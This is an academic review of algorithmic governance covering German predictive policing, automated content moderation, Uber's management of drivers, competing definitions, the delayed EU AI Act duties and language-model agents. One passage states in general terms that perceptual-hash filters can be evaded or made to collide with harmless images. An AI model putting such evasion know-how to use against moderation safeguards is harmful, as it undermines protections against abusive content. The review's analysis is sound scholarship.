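In *The algocracy as a new ideal type for government organizations*, Lorenz, Meijer and Schuppan (2021) construct a simplified model of an organisation that automates part of its professionals' judgement, and compare it with the Berlin police. They use "algocracy" differently from Aneesh, for whom code left workers only the options a programmer had provided. Berlin officers could still decide for themselves, but the researchers found that KrimPro, the force's forecasting software, influenced officers' professional assessments and centralised control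 over complex police work. *The algocracy*, a master's thesis on the same case, reports that rewards and pressure from superiors encouraged officers to use the forecasts.

Vepřek and colleagues, by contrast, classify Berlin as decentralised because local units interpret the probabilities. Both descriptions can be correct. A local planner may be free to ignore the forecast but will have to explain that decision if burglars then strike in the marked area, whereas following the forecast needs no explanation. Lorenz and colleagues studied power inside the organisation, so their study cannot show whether Berlin had fewer burglaries as a result of the forecasts. Some officers resisted, and the Berlin interviewee described colleagues asking, "what's that modern crap about?"

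Human checks can catch many errors made by automated systems, as an example from air travel shows. EU rules let authorities store the booking data of all passengers on flights into the EU from other countries and search it for matches and suspicious patterns. Between August 2018 and March 2019, the system in Germany produced around 94,000 technical matches. Staff of the Federal Criminal Police Office checked them by hand and found 277 correct, about 0.3%. Without these checks, the police might have pursued tens of thousands of travellers without cause.

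Platforms handle far more cases, and Gillespie (2020) remarks in *Content moderation, AI, and the question of scale* that this makes automation look to many people like the perfect response. In 2016, Facebook promised not to automatically remove material that matched the shared database. By the time of the Christchurch attack, it was automatically removing hundreds of thousands of matches. The company also said that it removed posts without review only where the software was likely to be more accurate than its reviewers. Gorwa and colleagues find this strange, since reviewers presumably supply the standard of correctness. The claim makes some sense if the software reproduces the considered view of many reviewers, since a single tired reviewer makes mistakes. But it can't be right about cases where that considered view is itself wrong.

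### What outsiders can know

North Rhine-Westphalia chose a decision tree, a model that reaches its forecast through a series of simple questions, because officials found it easy to explain. They were also considering neural networks, which might perform better but would be harder to follow. Even the decision tree was transparent mainly to the technical staff. Patrol officers learned enough to accept its suggestions, and the public learned less. None of the three officials raised the usual argument for secrecy, that criminals would exploit published forecasts, but they did worry about how citizens would react. One feared that residents of a marked area would demand "a phalanx of officers", and another that they would lose trust in a police force that knew of the risk and did nothing. These are stronger reasons to explain forecasts carefully than to withhold them, because citizens are supposed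 to demand better protection.

Platforms have a stronger case for secrecy. Anyone who knows how a perceptual hash works can look for changes that defeat it, or craft a banned image with the same hash as a harmless picture, such as a company logo, so that the platform later blocks the harmless picture. This justifies keeping the details from the public, but the companies also kept the database from vetted researchers and independent auditors.

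The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires a platform that removes a post to tell the user why and whether it used automated means. The platform must also publish reports that include indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of its automated tools, and it may not decide a user's complaint by automated means alone. The reported error rate can be too low if a company counts only the removals it reverses after a complaint, because some users whose posts were wrongly removed do not complain. A removal also counts as correct if it follows the company's rules, even if those rules are bad.

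### Multiple and contingent

German policing supports Katzenbach and Ulbricht's claim that algorithmic governance takes different forms in different places. Three police forces there, all trying to prevent burglary, made different choices about whether to buy or build their systems, which data to use, and who should interpret the results. Berlin found that adding income and infrastructure data made its model worse, while North Rhine-Westphalia paid for such data.

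The role of interests is clearest in content moderation. The media company Viacom sued YouTube for copyright infringement. Under such pressure, YouTube developed Content ID, which matches uploads against works that rights holders supply. The rights holder can have a matching video taken down or take a share of its advertising revenue, and even a user with a good legal defence may need months to win. Twitter was more reluctant to interfere with speech and built a filter that made posts it predicted to be low-quality less visible instead of deleting them.

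Shared databases may make moderation less varied across platforms. By 2019, thirteen companies were using the shared terrorism database, and most large platforms used Microsoft's PhotoDNA to find images of child abuse. When many sites check uploads against one list, a mistaken entry can remove a video from all of them, so its owner cannot turn to another. The companies keep their own definitions of terrorism, so a match need not lead to the same decision everywhere. But if they accept one another's entries without review to save time, as they easily might, their decisions will differ little despite their separate definitions.

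### Politics removed or provoked

Critics of depoliticisation worry that people will stop noticing the choices a system contains. Gorwa and colleagues fear that moderation will go the way of spam filtering. People once questioned which messages were unwanted, but filters became so convenient that hardly anyone thinks about it now. Facebook boasted of proactively removing 99.6% of terrorist propaganda, but it reported takedown numbers only for Islamic State and al-Qaeda. The percentage diverted attention from the political question of who counts as a terrorist. The University of Turku's *‘Crime before it happens’* similarly argues that the idea of pure automation in policing hides the chain of command behind the technology. The officials Vepřek and colleagues interviewed described their systems largely in business terms, as "lean" and efficient. Efficiency is a reasonable aim, but it doesn't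 explain why police should prioritise burglary over, say, domestic violence.

In *Algorithmen und Politisierung*, Ulbricht (2020) argues that algorithms are not depoliticising in principle and can also politicise, leading people to publicly dispute something they had accepted. Her cases come from the courts, social policy, employee monitoring and credit scoring. None concerns policing or moderation, but both fit her argument. Palantir's software led to a ruling by Germany's highest court, and person-based forecasts led to a prohibition in European law. When YouTube's systems removed thousands of videos that activists had posted to document atrocities in Syria, civil society groups protested that the company was erasing evidence.

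Algorithmic governance is contested unevenly. Disputes tend to arise where an identifiable person or group suffers a visible loss and has the means to complain. An activist notices that a video has disappeared, but a resident whom police stop may never learn that a forecast sent the officers to that street, and someone whose post a platform shows to fewer people may assume that it was dull. A conflict about an algorithm can also leave the underlying policy unchallenged. A city may argue for years about whether its burglary software is accurate and fair without discussing whether more patrols are the best way to spend the money.

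## How the concept has been used and disputed since 2019

Katzenbach and Ulbricht's concept is broad enough to cover burglary forecasts, upload filters and apps that manage drivers. Scholars writing about algorithmic governance since 2019 disagree about whether that breadth is useful and whether the concept should be used for more than description.

### With or without a purpose

Ulbricht has also worked with a narrower term, Karen Yeung's "algorithmic regulation", and edited a collection of articles about it with Yeung. In their introduction, Ulbricht and Yeung cite the 2019 article as a literature review that shows how many strands of research overlap. They organise their own inquiry around Yeung's definition, which requires a goal specified in advance.

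The best reason to require an intended aim is that it gives researchers something to measure a system against. If a city says its software should reduce benefit fraud, researchers can ask whether it does, what else it does and who chose that aim. Ulbricht and Yeung value the concept because it draws attention to intentions and to unintended consequences, which researchers can identify only if they know what was intended.

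Suppose a video site trains its recommender system to make people watch for longer. The system learns to offer the next episode just before midnight, and after a year regular viewers are going to bed half an hour later, which nobody at the company wanted. Under Yeung's definition, the recommender is still algorithmic regulation, because the company set out to change how long people watch, and the lost sleep is a side effect. A researcher using Katzenbach and Ulbricht's 2019 definition would reach much the same conclusion.

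If the company had only wanted to save viewers the trouble of searching, and had trained the software to predict which films they would rate highly, viewers would still stay up later. The system would then be algorithmic governance but not algorithmic regulation, because no one set out to influence behaviour. The effect on viewers is the same in both cases, but whether the system counts as regulation depends on the company's intent, which outsiders can seldom establish. That is a good argument for the broader concept, though it doesn't settle who is responsible for the effect.

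Ulbricht and Yeung concede that requiring a goal can be awkward, since in security work, for instance, the aim may be vague and may change as the system runs. They also admit that Yeung never defined a "decision", and that the concept largely takes the data as given, without asking where they come from. They call the concept a "skeleton" that other scholars can flesh out.

### The app as boss

Eyert, Irgmaier and Ulbricht (2020), in *Extending the framework of algorithmic regulation*, added some of that detail by returning to the case of Uber. They renamed Yeung's three components, changing information gathering to "representation", standard setting to "direction" and behaviour modification to "intervention". The first change is the most useful because Uber produces information rather than simply gathering it. It creates a driver's average rating of 4.6 stars by asking passengers to sum up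 a ride in one number, and a passenger may mark a driver down for a traffic jam as well as for dangerous driving.

According to *Control and coordination through algorithms* (2020), a Weizenbaum Institute summary of the study, Uber drivers gain some flexibility over when and where they work. But they lack the rights and benefits of earlier forms of employment, and the app heavily shapes their work, although Uber describes itself as a neutral mediator. Ulbricht and Yeung report a stronger finding from the same study, that drivers can hardly ever disobey in practice, because the app measures compliance closely and Uber can exclude them at any time.

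Krishnan Vasudevan and Ngai Keung Chan, who interviewed and observed Uber drivers, found that drivers had more freedom to act. Their study appeared in a journal issue that Gritsenko, Markham and colleagues introduced in *Algorithms, contexts, governance* (2022). The app makes work a kind of competitive game, and drivers respond with games of their own, such as tricking the system in small ways. The two studies are easier to reconcile than they look, because a driver may outwit the app and still have no say in how it calculates fares. But "almost impossible" is too strong a description of disobedience if drivers practise it regularly.

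### Governance by design

The political scientists Daria Gritsenko and Matthew Wood proposed a more specific meaning in *Algorithmic governance: a modes of governance approach* (2020). They start from three established ways of solving collective problems: hierarchy, in which an authority gives orders; self-governance, in which the parties look after themselves; and co-governance, in which they cooperate and share power. They add a fourth, governance by design, which works by arranging the choices people have, with the speed bump as the classic example. They distinguish the four by when the rules arise and how much time and effort those who govern must keep putting in.

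| | Much continuing effort | Little continuing effort |
|---|---|---|
| **Rules set in advance** | Hierarchy: an authority monitors compliance | Design: somebody arranges the available choices |
| **Rules emerge from interaction** | Co-governance: partners rely on trust and favours | Self-governance: each party controls itself |

Gritsenko and Wood argue that algorithms move the other three modes of governance towards design. Their example of hierarchy is the enforcement of speed limits. In Britain, they note, an automated camera system triggers a fixed penalty notice to the car's registered keeper, who can pay it or contest it in court. Enforcement costs less because police no longer have to wait by the road. But the camera cannot detect circumstances that an officer could see after stopping the car, such as a passenger in labour.

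Disinformation is their example of self-governance. American journalists have long policed themselves through bodies such as the Society of Professional Journalists, founded in 1909, whose code of ethics has no legal force. Social media companies at first worked in a similar way, investigating posts after users complained. From about 2015, and especially after false stories spread during the 2016 presidential election, they built more of their rules into software that automatically filters posts or warns about them. As a result, Facebook blocked campaigners trying to draw attention to racist language.

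Gritsenko and Wood use everyday favours, such as giving a colleague a lift or putting up a friend, as their example of co-governance. Uber and Airbnb extend these arrangements to strangers and replace personal trust with ratings. Gritsenko and Wood contrast these platforms with MamaBake, where people share meals, and Freegle, where they give away unwanted goods. Both sites let members contact one another directly, without algorithmic matching, and keep more of the old reciprocity. The comparison suggests that moving online does not by itself destroy cooperation. The test is imperfect, though, because Uber also involves payment and replaced taxis at least as much as lifts from friends.

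They find overall that algorithms increase efficiency and reduce the discretion of those who govern. They chose the three cases to illustrate the argument and did not measure either effect across a larger sample, so the finding is best read as a well-supported hypothesis. It also needs qualifying, because some of those who govern gain discretion. With speed cameras, the officer at the roadside loses some, but whoever decides how far over the limit a car must be to trigger the camera gains some. When critics said that Facebook was harming users' mental well-being, the company changed its algorithm to favour posts from friends and family, and a few managers and engineers thus had the discretion to alter what an enormous number of people saw.

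The narrower meaning has one clear advantage over the 2019 definition, because it contrasts algorithmic governance with something else. A researcher can ask whether a police force or a circle of friends has moved towards design, and may find that it has not.

### Context and legitimacy

Gritsenko's later work with Markham and others broadens the concept instead. They call algorithmic governance "arguably the broadest way to conceptualize the power of algorithms" and quote the 2019 definition with approval. They then conclude that the term applies whenever algorithmic systems intervene in social ordering. This drops the conditions about rules, coordination and complexity, so even the benefits office's spreadsheet formula would qualify.

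What they want from the concept is a way to study algorithms in context, and they distinguish four kinds:

- the people who design the system and their purposes;
- the other machines and databases it depends on;
- the society, culture and economy in which it has its effects;
- the everyday practices and beliefs of the people who deal with it.

Two studies support Katzenbach and Ulbricht's claim that algorithmic governance is contingent. Anu Masso and colleagues studied Ubenwa, a health app designed to detect birth asphyxia, a lack of oxygen around the time of birth. The app was developed in Canada, trained on data from babies in Mexico and tested in Nigeria. They found that the developers' assumption of universality caused tensions when the app reached local settings. Bidisha Chaudhuri followed one identification-based food welfare system across several locations in India and similarly found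 that what the algorithm did depended on how people used it. However, context has no natural boundary. Gritsenko and colleagues accept that researchers choose which context to address. A researcher who keeps adding context can explain any outcome after the event.

In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) asks whether anyone is entitled to govern through algorithms. He focuses on "algorithmic intermediaries", the systems through which people now communicate and deal with one another, such as social media, search engines and Uber. This category is narrower than Katzenbach and Ulbricht's. It includes platforms that moderate posts but excludes software that only analyses data for a human decision-maker, including most burglary forecasting.

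Lazar holds that power over others is always suspect, because it threatens individual liberty, equal relations between people and a society's ability to determine its own course. Those who exercise it must therefore justify what they use it for, how they use it and why they are entitled to use it. Good results satisfy only the first demand. Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews some of the company's moderation decisions, often reaches reasonable conclusions by careful procedures. In Lazar's view it still lacks authority to govern, because it exists only by the company's decision, and authority must come from the people subject to the power, through democratic procedures.

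Lazar uses an imagined online world, "Pre-Emptopolis", to show that familiar theories of authority are incomplete. Its software makes every forbidden act, such as theft or assault, impossible. Many theories of authority are about why people should obey the law. That question never arises in Pre-Emptopolis because nobody can disobey, but it still matters who decided what the inhabitants can do.

Lazar does not want to abolish algorithmic power, since people will keep using these systems and somebody has to stop users from abusing one another. The demand for democratic authorisation is hard to meet because a platform's users live under many governments, some of them undemocratic, and it is unclear which community should authorise its rules. Even so, Lazar's three demands address who sets a system's goals and by what right, which the 2019 typology leaves out.

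### Rules for the systems that rule

Michael Latzer and Natascha Just use the distinction between governance by and of algorithms to organise the whole field. In *Governance by and of Algorithms on the Internet*, they sort proposals for governing algorithms into four approaches, based on risks to the public, individual human rights, ethics, or general principles such as fairness and accountability. They also complain that there is little empirical research on the risks people actually experience, which makes it hard to base policy on evidence.

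The two kinds of governance meet when a law changes how a system governs people. Suppose a delivery company uses AI to assign work according to couriers' past behaviour. The software governs the couriers, and a law requiring human oversight governs the software. The law takes effect through a screen where a dispatcher can see why a courier received no shifts and reverse the decision. If the screen is confusing or the dispatcher has no time, the legal protection fails. Ulbricht and Yeung draw a similar warning from research on security databases, where people could hardly use the formal procedures for redress.

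The EU's AI Act contains duties of this kind, but the most important ones do not apply yet. Article 13 will require makers of high-risk systems to give the organisations that use them enough information to interpret the results. Article 14 will require makers to design the systems so that a person can understand their limits, override them and stop them. These articles were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July 2026, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. According to the National Law Review, the delay covers AI in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, among other areas. It also covers the assessments of fundamental rights that police forces will have to make before using high-risk systems.

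| Duty under the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Tell people that they are dealing with a chatbot; label deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark AI-generated content, for systems on the market before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Transparency and human oversight for high-risk systems in areas such as employment and policing | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for AI built into products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

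The duty to mark content from older systems took effect this week, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. A company must already tell its couriers that its helpdesk is a chatbot, but the software that assigns their shifts has another year to meet the Act's standards. *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*, by the law firm Cooley, attributes the delay mainly to the late arrival of technical standards, without which companies could not know exactly how to comply. That is a fair reason for a delay, but couriers must still wait longer for protection.

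The delay also fits a wider pattern. *Governing AI Decision‐Making* (Mark and Morison, 2025) compares policy documents from the United States, the EU and China. The United States defines the problem as a lack of innovation, the EU as a lack of trust and China as a threat to stability, but all three have moved towards softer rules since 2024. Softer rules are still regulation, and the July amendments also added new prohibitions.

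Older European laws cover part of the gap. Since 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. Since 2020, online marketplaces have had to tell the businesses that sell on them the main factors that determine rankings. The GDPR also lets people request the data that a company holds about them. *Algorithmic Governmentality, Digital Sovereignty, and Agency Affordances* describes a study in which 47 master's students requested their data from a platform such as TikTok or Netflix and kept a diary of what they learned. In the study's survey, 77% had never made such a request, although they were taking a course on data and privacy.

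Transparency and oversight can also be present without doing much good. Article 13 requires that the company using a system be informed, whereas Katzenbach and Ulbricht's dimension of transparency concerns outsiders, though other articles of the Act give the people affected some rights to information. Public bodies are often reluctant to disclose even basic facts, and Mark and Morison cite a finding that only 5% of the AI systems reported in the Dutch government appear in its public register. The computer scientist Reuben Binns argues in Ulbricht and Yeung's collection that human oversight does not by itself secure justice in the individual case.

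### Language models and agents

In 2020, Latzer and Just could describe all the AI in the internet services they discussed as "narrow", meaning that it solved well-defined problems. Large language models handle almost any request that people can put into words. They therefore raise questions about two parts of the 2019 definition, that algorithmic governance is based on rules and that it relies on coordination between actors.

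Lazar argues that such models govern their users, and cites how companies train them as evidence. A company first trains a model to follow instructions. One copy of the model then writes pairs of answers to many prompts, and another copy judges which answer in each pair better fits a list of written principles. The company uses these judgements to train the model further, until it reliably produces acceptable answers. Lazar points out that this training, usually described as controlling the model, also controls users, because the model refuses some of their requests, such as for help with a bomb.

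Anthropic's first list of principles for its model Claude drew on sources as different as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. The principles were rules, but they overlapped and sometimes conflicted, with no order of priority, so much of the interpretation was left to the model. Lazar concludes that the model exercises power alongside the company, because its makers can neither foresee nor fully control each decision. This does not make the model morally responsible.

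The word "rules" still fits in one sense, because courts work with rules even though a judge who applies a vague constitution also has to interpret it. But a judge publishes reasons that bind later courts to some extent, while a model may treat two similar requests differently without anyone noticing. People can then no longer use the rules to predict how the system will treat them, and so lose one of the main benefits of having rules.

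Gritsenko and Wood argued in 2020 that even machine learning stays within boundaries set beforehand, since a system needs feedback or new training data before it can revise its decisions. That described the classifiers of the time well, but a language model can apply a new rule without retraining, as it does in content moderation. Its training still limits what it can do, but those limits are so wide and so hard to state that users learn very little from hearing they were "set beforehand". Gritsenko and Wood's idea of governance by design still holds in a weaker form, in which the designer shapes the system's tendencies without choosing its particular responses.

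AI agents, systems that carry out a series of actions towards a goal, raise the question of coordination. Suppose a tenant's AI agent and a landlord's agree on a rent by exchanging messages that neither person reads. One can still call this coordination between the tenant and the landlord, as if each had hired a broker. Lazar took roughly this view in 2024. He held that relations with bots had so far come down to relations between people, but he expected that generative AI might change this.

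The broker comparison works less well when there are many agents. Suppose hundreds of tenants use agents built on the same model, and these agents have learned that an offer 5% above the advertised rent usually succeeds. They offer €1,050 for a flat advertised at €1,000. The landlords' agents notice and advertise the next similar flat at €1,050, and the tenants' agents offer about €1,103. Rents go up although no tenant, landlord or AI company set out to raise them.

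Yeung's definition would exclude this rent increase, because nobody specified it as a goal. The tenants authorised their agents only to find flats, and the pattern of the agents' bidding raised the rent. The 2019 definition includes the increase, provided that "rules" covers habits a model has learned and "coordination" covers adjustments between machines acting for people. Both words then convey less than they do when applied to a speed limit or a benefits office. The AI Act's duty to disclose a chatbot would not help, since it protects people who deal with a machine, and here the machines are dealing with each other.
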